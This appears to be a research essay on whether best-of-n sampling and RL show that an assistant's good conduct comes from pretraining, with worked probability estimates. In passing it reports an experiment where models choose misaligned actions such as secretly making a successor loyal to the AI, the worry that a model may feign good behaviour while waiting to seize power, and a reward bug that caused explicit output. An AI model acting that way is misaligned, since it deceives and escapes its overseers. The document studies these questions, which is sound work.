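The last row is a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. Selection brought the pretrained model close to the RL-trained one in mathematics, but it improved helpfulness by only about 1.5 points. The pretrained model may rarely produce helpful responses, or its probabilities may be a poor guide to which responses are helpful. A good reward model might have picked better responses. The experiment didn't test honesty or harmlessness.

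*RAIN* (2023) uses the model's own judgment instead of its probabilities. The model evaluates its text as it writes and can rewind to try something else. The paper concludes that models can align themselves this way without fine-tuning, though generation takes longer. The method requires a model that can recognize a good response as well as write one.

### A thousand examples, or three

Another way to find out what a pretrained model can already do is to fine-tune it on very few examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, without RL. They took 750 of the pairs from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. They then tested the model on 300 new prompts. People rated its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least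 as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. Their results on safety were weaker than those on helpfulness. The training set included 13 examples of how to respond to toxic or malicious prompts. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit.

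In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted base models to act as assistants without changing their weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and a few example exchanges before the user's request. The system prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that may refuse requests. OpenAI models scored the responses from 1 to 5, rating helpfulness on 800 ordinary prompts and safety on 200 adversarial or malicious ones.

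| Llama 2 70B | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with a simple question template | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Pretrained, with system prompt and one example | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Pretrained, with system prompt and three examples | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Chat version, trained with SFT and RLHF | 4.50 | 5.00 |

The single example in the second row was about renewable energy, not how to handle a harmful request, yet the safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88. The 7-billion-parameter model needed more prompting, scoring 1.57 with the simple template, 1.97 with plain examples and no system prompt, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples and 4.97 with eight. Both pretrained models could respond safely but seldom did until a prompt described the kind of assistant to imitate.

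Lin and colleagues also measured how much alignment training changes individual tokens. They had Llama 2 7B's chat version answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the pretrained model ranked the token the chat model had chosen at each position. It was the pretrained model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were largely stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

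These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. At every position, the pretrained model was given the text that the chat model had written so far. If a response opens with "Sorry, I cannot", most of the remaining words are easy to predict, but the opening determines whether the model refuses. Small differences in probability also compound over a response. In 200 tokens, about 15 would fall outside the pretrained model's top three. If it gave each of those a 5% chance, it would produce all 15 about three times in 10²⁰ attempts. Good responses could be less rare than that, because other wordings could be just as good. But a small share of changed tokens doesn't show that best-of-n sampling from the pretrained model could match the chat model.

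Later work questioned how widely the hypothesis applies. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that LIMA and its successors mainly tested chatbot-style conversation, which needs mostly cosmetic changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such studies show that superficial methods can achieve some alignment, but not how much of alignment is superficial. Lin and colleagues themselves say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

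### Success within k attempts

Researchers have studied pretrained models' abilities most thoroughly on tasks where a program can check the answer. They often count a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The share of problems solved this way, called pass@k, is the accuracy that best-of-k sampling would have with a perfect scorer.

Suppose model A always solves the same half of the problems in a test and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem 10% of the time. With one attempt per problem, A scores 50% and B scores 10%. With 16 attempts, A still scores 50%, but B scores 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If RL turned B into A, it would raise single-attempt accuracy fivefold but halve the number of problems the model can solve.

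Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual problems. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models they were trained from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues used pretrained starting models for mathematics but mostly fine-tuned ones for the other tasks.

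With many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. The pretrained model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that RL made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's reasoning did add new ones.

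Some other results fit this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right after RL. Before RL, the model got them all wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled from that original model instead, it solved 23.5% of the problems with one attempt, 78% within 8 and all 29 within 64. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that RL usually promotes tokens that were already plausible under the starting model, even where it changes the predictions most.

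However, the crossing curves are less reliable than they first appeared. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested nine public RL-trained models at the usual limits on response length. Only one narrowly showed both a statistically supported lead with few samples and a loss with many, and none did after correction for multiple tests. The length limit alone could create or hide a crossing, because the models before RL training reached it more often.

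With a much higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two RL-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their shared starting model at between 11 and about 60 attempts. The evidence did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. All four had started from models already trained on another model's reasoning, so none of the starting models was purely pretrained. Yang also trained four models with RL directly from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. These four fell behind it at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

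Yang traces the losses to 2–3% of problems, on which the RL-trained model settles on one wrong answer. Before RL, one starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. Afterwards, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Despite the overall decline, RL improved results on most hard problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also warns against reading too much into the decline. Continued training on problems the model can already solve lowers the within-256 score, whether or not the model learns anything new elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, the model became able to solve some problems during RL that it could not solve at first.

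Longer training can help too. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short RL mainly fixed the format of answers, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The starting point also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved success at both 1 and 32 attempts, while RL after supervised fine-tuning only made answers the model could already produce more likely. In *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, the model did better with two attempts after RL than the starting model did with 16.

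An ability can't be shown to be new with only 16 or 32 attempts. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt has a 15% chance of appearing within 16 attempts and a 92% chance within 256.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that RL has trouble with problems a model never solves, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of RL depends on what the model could do beforehand. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but rarely combines them, RL may teach the combination. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's tests on small models with artificial tasks, some models had mastered every separate step but gained nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution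 during training. Adding a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps made RL effective.

### Why pretraining might supply good answers

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical explanation of why predicting text could prepare a model for best-of-n selection. They compare the model with a target policy, such as one that always answers correctly. For a given N, they measure the fraction of responses drawn from the target that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. A lower fraction means better coverage.

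Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time on nine prompts out of ten and 0.1% of the time on the tenth. A target model that always answers correctly is about 3 times as likely to give a correct answer on the first nine prompts and 1,000 times as likely on the last. At N = 64, this ratio exceeds N on 10% of prompts. Best-of-64 with a perfect checker would fail on about 9.4% of prompts, nearly all of them difficult ones. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage, meaning that the ratio rarely exceeds N, is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed.

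They also prove that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves the average prediction loss. To see how the two can differ, suppose one in 10,000 responses in the source text is of a certain type, and the training sample contains none. A simple model fitted to that sample gives the type zero probability, so its KL divergence from the source is infinite, but its coverage is off by only one in 10,000.

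The argument assumes that the pretraining data contains good responses with at least some minimum probability. This is plausible for mathematics, since the web has many worked solutions. For good conduct, the assumption's plausibility depends on how often people in the data admit ignorance or decline to help with a crime, and on whether the model predicts that an AI assistant would do the same.

### Correct answers and good conduct

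A pretrained model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts can reach the answer, but this is not evidence that the model is honest or harmless. Even one safe response in 256 shows only that it can respond safely, because users would still be exposed to the other 255 responses.

Further training improved one aspect of honesty but worsened another in *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025), which compares pretrained, fine-tuned and fully aligned models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the pretrained model scored 10.4, the fine-tuned model 30.6 and the aligned model 29.0. On AbstainQA, which tests whether a model declines to answer when appropriate, the pretrained model scored 62.9, the fine-tuned model 49.4 and the aligned model 44.4.

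Some evidence suggests that pretrained models can at least recognize harmful requests. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes RL on a pretrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with only a simple safety reward and no supervised safety examples. The model recognized harmful content early in training and later became less likely to refuse harmless requests. The training looks more like strengthening an existing ability than creating one, though the ability may have come from assistant text in the pretraining data.

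### Refusals and assistant text in the training data

The LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* reports that three pretrained models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, while their chat versions refused 90%. A response counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

We can't tell from a rate like this how well best-of-n would work. The post's researchers always took the most likely next token, so each model gave one fixed answer per request. In a later test, Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of requests. If Pythia had a 13% chance of refusing any request on each draw, best-of-16 with a perfect scorer would refuse 89% of them. If it always refused the same 13 requests out of 100 and never refused the rest, best-of-16 would refuse only 13%.

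One confound is that a current pretrained model may refuse because it has already seen assistants refuse. Text from the web now includes many ChatGPT conversations, and developers deliberately add instructions and answers to pretraining data. Commenters on the post quote Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, which describes pretraining data that includes "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered the data for Gemma 2 to reduce unsafe text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a more recent model, mentions a "reasoning stage" in the training of the base version.

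Two of the three models in the post, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were released after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's. The researchers also found an internal signal that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in both pretrained models, as earlier research had found in chat models. This suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

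LLaMA 1 7B was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were usually short and were often claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Removing the same signal didn't stop these refusals. One of the post's researchers suggests that "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" is simply something people often write online. Such a refusal protects the user as well as any other, but it is weak evidence that the model distinguishes right from wrong. LLaMA 1 also sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering, so its odd refusals may partly reflect limited ability.

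The pretrained Llama 2 models scored only about 1.5 out of 5 for safety in the URIAL tests, which seems inconsistent with refusing half of harmful requests. But the two results came from different models, prompts and scoring methods. Small edits to a prompt can also greatly change what a pretrained model writes, according to the post, so no single number describes how such a model behaves.

### Changing the pretraining data

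Researchers can separate these influences by training models from scratch on different data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model used ordinary data, and another used data with most discussion of AI removed. The third used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, and the fourth used a similar mix in which they behave well.

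The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and offered it two actions. For instance, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often the pretrained models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

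| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary data favored the aligned action only slightly. Removing text about AI strengthened that preference, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI, including science fiction and safety research, leads models to predict that AI systems will misbehave. Adding examples of aligned behavior had a much larger effect. The drop to 9% misaligned choices is partly due to training on about 2,800 aligned documents for each question, but this can't fully explain the drop to 6% on questions without matching documents.

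Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, so this experiment doesn't show that good conduct emerges from ordinary human text. In effect, Tice and colleagues moved some alignment training into pretraining. The test also asked models to choose between two written options, which is easier than responding well unaided. A model that picks the aligned action in a test might not carry it out as an agent.

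The differences partly persisted after later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set of questions, versus 9% for the model whose pretraining included aligned-AI documents. Adding those documents only during the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

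The model that had seen misaligned-AI documents also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. If so, a pretrained model's behaviour is an unreliable guide to how well it will behave after assistant training.

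## What best-of-n's success shows about the pretrained model

When best-of-n works with a modest n, the model that supplied the samples must already have been giving good responses fairly often, and we can calculate a minimum for how often. It is tempting to go further and conclude that most of an assistant's alignment comes from pretraining. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. Best-of-n can't raise the rate of a behaviour from p to more than 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.
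2. At modest n, best-of-n responses are about as good as those of RL-trained models.
3. So the reference model must already have produced such responses at a substantial rate.
4. So most of the alignment was in the prior, meaning the pretrained model, and later training only brought it out.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, so this is a reconstruction. The closest published arguments make narrower claims. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) concludes that what an aligned model writes corresponds to the useful part of what its base model would write. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, discuss the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that RLHF only conditions a pretrained model's predictions and doesn't create a new kind of agent. They focus on how such a model would generalize and don't claim that it would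 behave well. Karan and Du make a similar inference about ability, concluding that ordinary sampling underuses what pretrained models can do because sampling alone brought a pretrained model close to an RL-trained one at reasoning.

The cap is a theorem, and the head-to-head experiments broadly support the claim about equal quality. Most of the difficulty is in working out what these two results imply.

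### How often the reference model behaved well

Suppose judges find a best-of-n response acceptable with probability a. Rearranging the cap gives the lowest possible rate p for single draws from the reference model:

p ≥ 1 − (1 − a)^(1/n)

If best-of-16 sampling produces an acceptable response 95% of the time, then at least 17% of the reference model's individual samples are acceptable. This is because all 16 samples can be unacceptable at most 5% of the time, and 0.05^(1/16) is 0.829. For best-of-64 at the same 95% rate, the minimum is 4.6%.

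| Acceptable after selection | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 52.7% | 17.1% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 68.4% | 25.0% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 82.2% | 35.1% | 10.2% | 2.7% |

These minimums assume a scorer that always picks an acceptable response if there is one. A worse scorer raises them. If the scorer picks an acceptable response only 98% of the time when one is available, the 17.1% minimum rises to 19.6%.

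Whether such rates are "substantial" depends on n. Success at n = 4 means that the reference model behaved well more often than not, but best-of-n can succeed at n = 64 even if the model behaves unacceptably 95% of the time, which is too often to call it aligned.

The calculation also works for averages over prompts. Each extra point of p adds less to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ than the one before, so the curve bends downwards, and averaging over prompts with different values of p can't give more than the curve's value at the average p. If best-of-16 is acceptable on 95% of a varied set of prompts, the reference model's average rate is therefore still at least 17%. But very different models can produce that 95%:

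| Reference model's single-draw rate | Average rate | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% on every prompt | 17.1% | 95% | 99.999% |
| 50% on 95% of prompts, 0% on the rest | 47.5% | 95% | 95% |
| 100% on 95% of prompts, 0% on the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The models in the last two rows never behave well on 5% of prompts, but you can't see this from their high averages. If those prompts are the requests for help with a crime, the average is nearly useless as a measure of safety. You can detect the problem by raising n, because the rate of good behavior stops improving.

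Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons, learns which response is better but not whether either is good enough. On hard prompts, best-of-n may therefore return the least bad of many unacceptable responses with no sign that it is unacceptable, and the risk of wrongly accepting one grows with n. Rho and Lee add an outside option to the comparisons so that the reward model also learns which responses are acceptable. The operator then samples in small batches and stops when a response passes. This reduced reliability failures by 70% in a film-review sentiment task.

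The evidence for the argument has the same problem, because most best-of-n experiments report only win rates. A comparison with RL helps only if someone has rated the RL-trained model in absolute terms. If 90% of that model's responses are acceptable and best-of-64 matches it, then at least 3.5% of the reference model's responses are acceptable.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes applying RL to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first, using 60,000 human labels on two summarization tasks. The researchers checked 30 summaries per task for accuracy. Before RL, 6 were accurate on each task. After RL, 26 were accurate for Reddit posts and 29 for news articles. If each of the pretrained model's samples had a 20% chance of being accurate, best-of-n would need at least 10 samples to match RL on the Reddit posts and 16 on the news articles, even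 if it always picked an accurate summary when there was one.

The RL-trained models were so accurate because they mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The pretrained model already copied the first three words of a Reddit post 1.3% of the time and of a news article 10.4% of the time. RL raised these rates to 28.3% and 77.6%. To match them, best-of-n would need at least 26 samples for Reddit posts and 14 for news articles. In this case, training amplified a behavior that the pretrained model already showed at a measurable rate. Honesty about one's own mistakes may be harder to find in a pretrained model than copying is.

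### The reference model had already been fine-tuned

Most of the experiments behind the argument sampled from a fine-tuned model. If best-of-16 does well with such a model, the 17% minimum applies to that model, not to the pretrained one. Best-of-n can make good conduct at most n times more likely, but supervised fine-tuning changes the weights and has no such limit. Fine-tuning could in principle have raised good conduct from one response in a million to one in two.

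In the discussion of *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one side held that imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF. The other replied that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. If imitation does work nearly as well, a few extra samples should close the gap between a fine-tuned model and an RL-trained one, whatever the pretrained model was like.

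Defenders of the argument can reply that fine-tuning itself needs very little data, and that a good prompt can replace much of it, as the experiments in the previous section showed. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* strengthens this reply by showing that pretrained Llama 2 and Mistral models wrote responses very similar to those of their aligned versions when given well-chosen examples and hints about which words to use.

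This shows that the pretrained models could write such responses, but the prompts supplied information about which ones to write. The same work finds that an aligned model's longer answers often combine distinct answers that the pretrained model would give separately. Best-of-n can't combine samples, so it can return a combined answer only if the pretrained model writes one by itself.

*Represented but misread* (2026) distinguishes what a model represents from how it uses that representation. Post-training left the internal representation of a text largely intact and mainly affected the positions after the text, where the model uses what it has read. In some models, less information was available at the point of answering after post-training than before. Users care about how a model acts, and a pretrained model may well represent the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one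 without acting on it.

We could settle this for any one model by sampling from its pretrained version and counting the acceptable responses. If one in 1,000 is acceptable, best-of-16 can succeed at most 1.6% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one acceptable response takes about 3,000 draws. In that case, we couldn't attribute the fine-tuned model's 17% rate to the pretrained model.

### What the scorer contributes

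The scorer can account for all of best-of-n's success even though its choice carries little information. Choosing one response out of 64 takes at most six bits, since 64 is 2⁶. But suppose a model answers yes/no questions by guessing. Each guess has a 50% chance of being right, so best-of-16 with a perfect checker gets 99.998% of the questions right. The guesses contain no information about the correct answers. All of that information comes from the checker, which needs to supply only one bit per question.

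Open-ended responses are different because guessing doesn't produce them. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 100-token response has a log-probability of about −1,082 nats under uniformly random typing, but might have −100 nats under a language model. The model has then contributed nearly a thousand nats, compared with at most 3.2 from best-of-64. However, grammar and relevance account for most of the model's contribution. The few nats that the scorer supplies can be enough to determine whether a response is true or false, or whether it refuses or complies.

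Training the scorer also takes a lot of human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so 64,000 comparisons carry at most 64,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes.

Whether that is a lot depends on how much a pretrained model lacks. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure this by the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given performance. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, and they compress each as far as they can.

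Three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version needed far more, about 25 million bits (3 megabytes), to reach its best score on following instructions. After post-training, bits beyond the first 10,000 made little difference.

By this measure, the human choices behind a reward model contain more information than a pretrained model needs to improve greatly at mathematics, but much less than it needs to follow instructions as well as it can. The scorer adds little information compared with the terabytes of pretraining data, but enough to matter. The comparison is rough because the program lengths are only upper limits, the post-training data included training examples for both tests, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately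 call their models "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned".

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model too, so part of its judgment comes from pretraining. This only slightly strengthens the case that alignment is already present in the base model, because being able to recognize good conduct after thousands of corrections is different from tending to behave well. When Karan and Du used no human judgments and selected by the pretrained model's own probabilities, performance on mathematics improved a great deal, but general helpfulness hardly improved.

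### Selecting for the opposite trait

If we reverse a scorer's ranking, best-of-n returns the response that originally ranked lowest. The KL bound stays the same, and so does the maximum win rate, as long as the judge also prefers bad responses. Successfully selecting for politeness is therefore weak evidence that the model is polite, unless selecting for rudeness works less well.

Suppose 60% of a model's replies are polite, 30% are neutral and 10% are rude. With perfect scorers, best-of-64 returns a polite reply practically always when we select for politeness, and a rude one 99.9% of the time when we select for rudeness. Success rates at n = 64 therefore don't distinguish a trait the model usually shows from one it shows occasionally. The number of samples needed for at least a 95% chance of success is more informative, because politeness needs 4 and rudeness needs 29. A larger gap is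 stronger evidence that the model tends towards good conduct, rather than merely being able to produce a wide range of behavior.

Researchers have measured how bad pretrained models' worst outputs are. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports the expected toxicity of the most toxic of n outputs, which is the average score of best-of-n with a toxicity classifier as the scorer. Without a prompt, the most toxic of 100 GPT-2 outputs scored 0.65 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. All five models in the study passed 0.5 within 100 outputs, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. One model scored significantly lower when set to write like Wikipedia, so the range of outputs depends on context as well as on the model.

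A pretrained model can produce toxic text even from harmless prompts. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a large pretrained model, found that among 25 continuations of a low-toxicity prompt, at least one was very likely to be text that most reviewers would call toxic. If "very likely" means 90%, the average rate is at least 9% per draw. At that rate, best-of-n that selects for toxicity would regularly produce toxic text even with a modest n.

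An accident in the 2019 summarization project, during separate experiments on the tone of continuations, came close to the opposite-trait test for RL. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured text people disliked while still keeping it natural. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The same pretrained model and method could therefore produce either what people liked or what they had been told to reject, depending on the sign of the reward.

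Scorers can also amplify traits that nobody meant to select for. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) applied best-of-n to an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The share of responses with bold text or lists grew with n, and it typically grew more when the reward model's training data favoured that formatting.

The range of responses may be narrower in recent tuned models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes best-of-16 selection from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with one scorer for adult readers and another for children. The scorers learned to tell another model's demonstrations and GPT-OSS-20B's own responses apart well. But choosing the best of 16 helped only modestly for the two audiences, probably because the candidates were too alike. A tuned model that very rarely gives rude replies would pass the opposite-trait test, but we would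 have to ask whether pretraining or tuning had made those replies rare.

### Approval on ordinary prompts

A reference model that pleases judges most of the time may not be aligned in the sense that matters most. If judges approve all 1,000 responses in a test, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, since a model that fails that often has about a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 approved. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million responses.

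Average scores don't show how often a model produces very bad outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports a test on a very small language model that writes only two tokens, so researchers could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Several training methods reached nearly the same average reward, but one that searched for bad outputs and trained against them made those outputs far rarer than standard RL did. Standard RL rarely samples bad outputs once they are uncommon, so it gets little training signal from them. Best-of-n and RL could likewise match in average quality but differ greatly in how often they produce very bad outputs.

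Judges can also approve of the wrong thing. In the 2019 summarization experiments, labelers preferred the RL-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. The researchers wanted summaries in the model's own words, but the model copied sentences from the source text. They suspect that labelers working quickly mainly checked for copying, which is easy to spot.

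High-stakes situations are harder still. Buck Shlegeris, whose post started the debate about filtering, listed cases in which human judges don't know whether an action is good or are wrong about it. He added that even perfect feedback wouldn't stop a model that behaves well while it waits for an opportunity to seize power. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues note that rewarding helpfulness might lead a model to predict either a helpful AI or one that pretends to be, and both would score well on ordinary prompts.

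None of this favours RL over best-of-n, since both use the same judges. The objection is to the word "alignment" in the argument's conclusion. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the reference model often wrote responses people approved of on the prompts they tested.

### Other routes to the same quality

RL and best-of-n can reach equal quality in different ways. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, stress that an average gain can come from making common successes more reliable or from uncovering rare ones. Suppose a model solves easy problems half the time and hard ones once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-16 with a perfect checker solves 99.998% of the easy problems and 1.6% of the hard ones. Ideal KL-regularized RL multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. With a factor of 1,000, it solves 99.9% of the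 easy problems and 50% of the hard ones. The difference would be hard to notice on a test made up mostly of easy problems.

Real RL may never find the rare successes it would need to reinforce, and this depends partly on the objective. Ordinary RL gains as much from raising a success rate from 90% to 100% as from raising it from 0% to 10%, and the first is usually easier. Matrenok and colleagues work out what happens if training instead rewards at least one success in k attempts. The optimal policy is the same as for ordinary RL with the reward on each prompt multiplied by

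k × (1 − s)^(k−1),

where s is the success rate the policy ends up with. For k = 4, the multiplier is 0.004 on a prompt where s is 90% and 2.9 where s is 10%. The pressure moves almost entirely to hard prompts. RL's tendency to amplify what a model already does well is therefore partly a consequence of what developers reward, and we can't treat it as a fixed limit on what training can add.

Experiments disagree on whether RL teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't already solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised success on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered success within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that RL found essentially no problems the model couldn't already solve. *KARL* reaches the opposite conclusion about search agents. Questions that the starting model always or never answered correctly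 were removed before training, and the trained agent still solved some questions it had previously failed. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes the question as under active debate, with some researchers attributing the outcome to the training data and the type of task. In settings like KARL's, RL has found solutions that sampling at modest n would have missed.

Mild selection explains only part of best-of-n's success. Best-of-16 moves a model by at most 1.84 nats of KL divergence, and selection this mild seldom finds the scorer's worst errors. But that doesn't explain why the selected responses are good, because mild selection from a bad model gives bad responses. Best-of-n needs both a reference model that produces enough good responses and an n too small to reach the ones the scorer overrates. An experiment at a single n can't show which contributes more.

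### Good conduct over a long task

Most of the experiments score one response at a time. An AI agent may take dozens of steps, and good conduct at each step is a much weaker guarantee over the whole task. If an agent behaves well at 90% of steps and the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a task are good is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

Best-of-16 over complete attempts would give a 7.9% chance of at least one wholly good attempt, and best-of-64 would give 28%. Reaching 95% takes about 580 samples. A reference model can therefore look well behaved in conversation but rarely produce a long attempt that is well behaved throughout.

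Small changes in the chance that each step is good greatly change the number of samples needed. At 99%, three in five attempts are good at every step, and 4 samples are enough. At 50%, about 3 × 10¹⁵ samples would be needed.

We can also run the calculation backwards. If best-of-64 does give wholly good attempts 95% of the time on a 50-step task, single attempts must be wholly good at least 4.6% of the time. The fiftieth root of 0.046 is 0.94, so the agent must behave well at an average of 94% of steps, given that it has behaved well so far. For a single response, the same success at n = 64 would have shown only a 4.6% rate. Success on long tasks is therefore much better evidence of a good reference model, whether or not the steps are independent. (The average here is a geometric mean.)

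The number of samples we need depends on whether failures are independent across steps and attempts. Suppose the agent behaves well throughout 90% of its attempts and badly throughout the rest. Its rate of good behavior per step is 90%, and two samples give a 99% chance of at least one good attempt. If the agent always misbehaves at the same five steps out of 50, its rate per step is also 90%, but no number of samples will produce a good attempt.

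Selecting at each step takes far fewer samples than selecting among whole attempts, provided a scorer can detect a bad step immediately. Best-of-3 raises the rate of good steps to 99.9% and the chance of an attempt with no bad steps to 95%, using 150 sampled steps instead of the 29,000 needed with whole-attempt selection. The drawback is that the cap on harmful behaviour compounds over the steps. Both methods require that the operator can discard rejected samples without consequences. This is easy with text, but an agent can't unsend an email, so whole-attempt selection only works in a simulation or where the operator can undo the agent's actions.

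### What each reading predicts

The explanations for best-of-n's success make different predictions about what happens as n grows and as scorers and models improve.

| Reading | More samples | Better scorers | More capable pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model leans towards good conduct | Most of the gain comes in the first few samples | Small gains | Single draws improve, and opposite traits need more samples |
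| The model has a broad range and the scorer chooses | Gains continue to large n, for bad traits too | Large gains | Good and bad responses both become more skilful |
| Fine-tuning supplied the good conduct | Rapid gains from the fine-tuned model, slow ones from the pretrained model | Little help for the pretrained model at modest n | Little change in conduct without assistant training |
| Selection is too mild to exploit the scorer | Quality peaks and then falls | The peak moves to a larger n | The peak stays where it is |

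With a perfect scorer, the drop in failure rate as n grows would show how often the pretrained model already behaves well. The failure rate at each n is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the prompts, where p is the chance that a single sample is good. A model that behaves well 80% of the time on every prompt fails 0.16% of the time at n = 4. One that behaves well 5% of the time on every prompt fails 81% of the time at n = 4 and 3.8% at n = 64. If the failure rate levels off above zero as n grows, the model almost never behaves well on some prompts.

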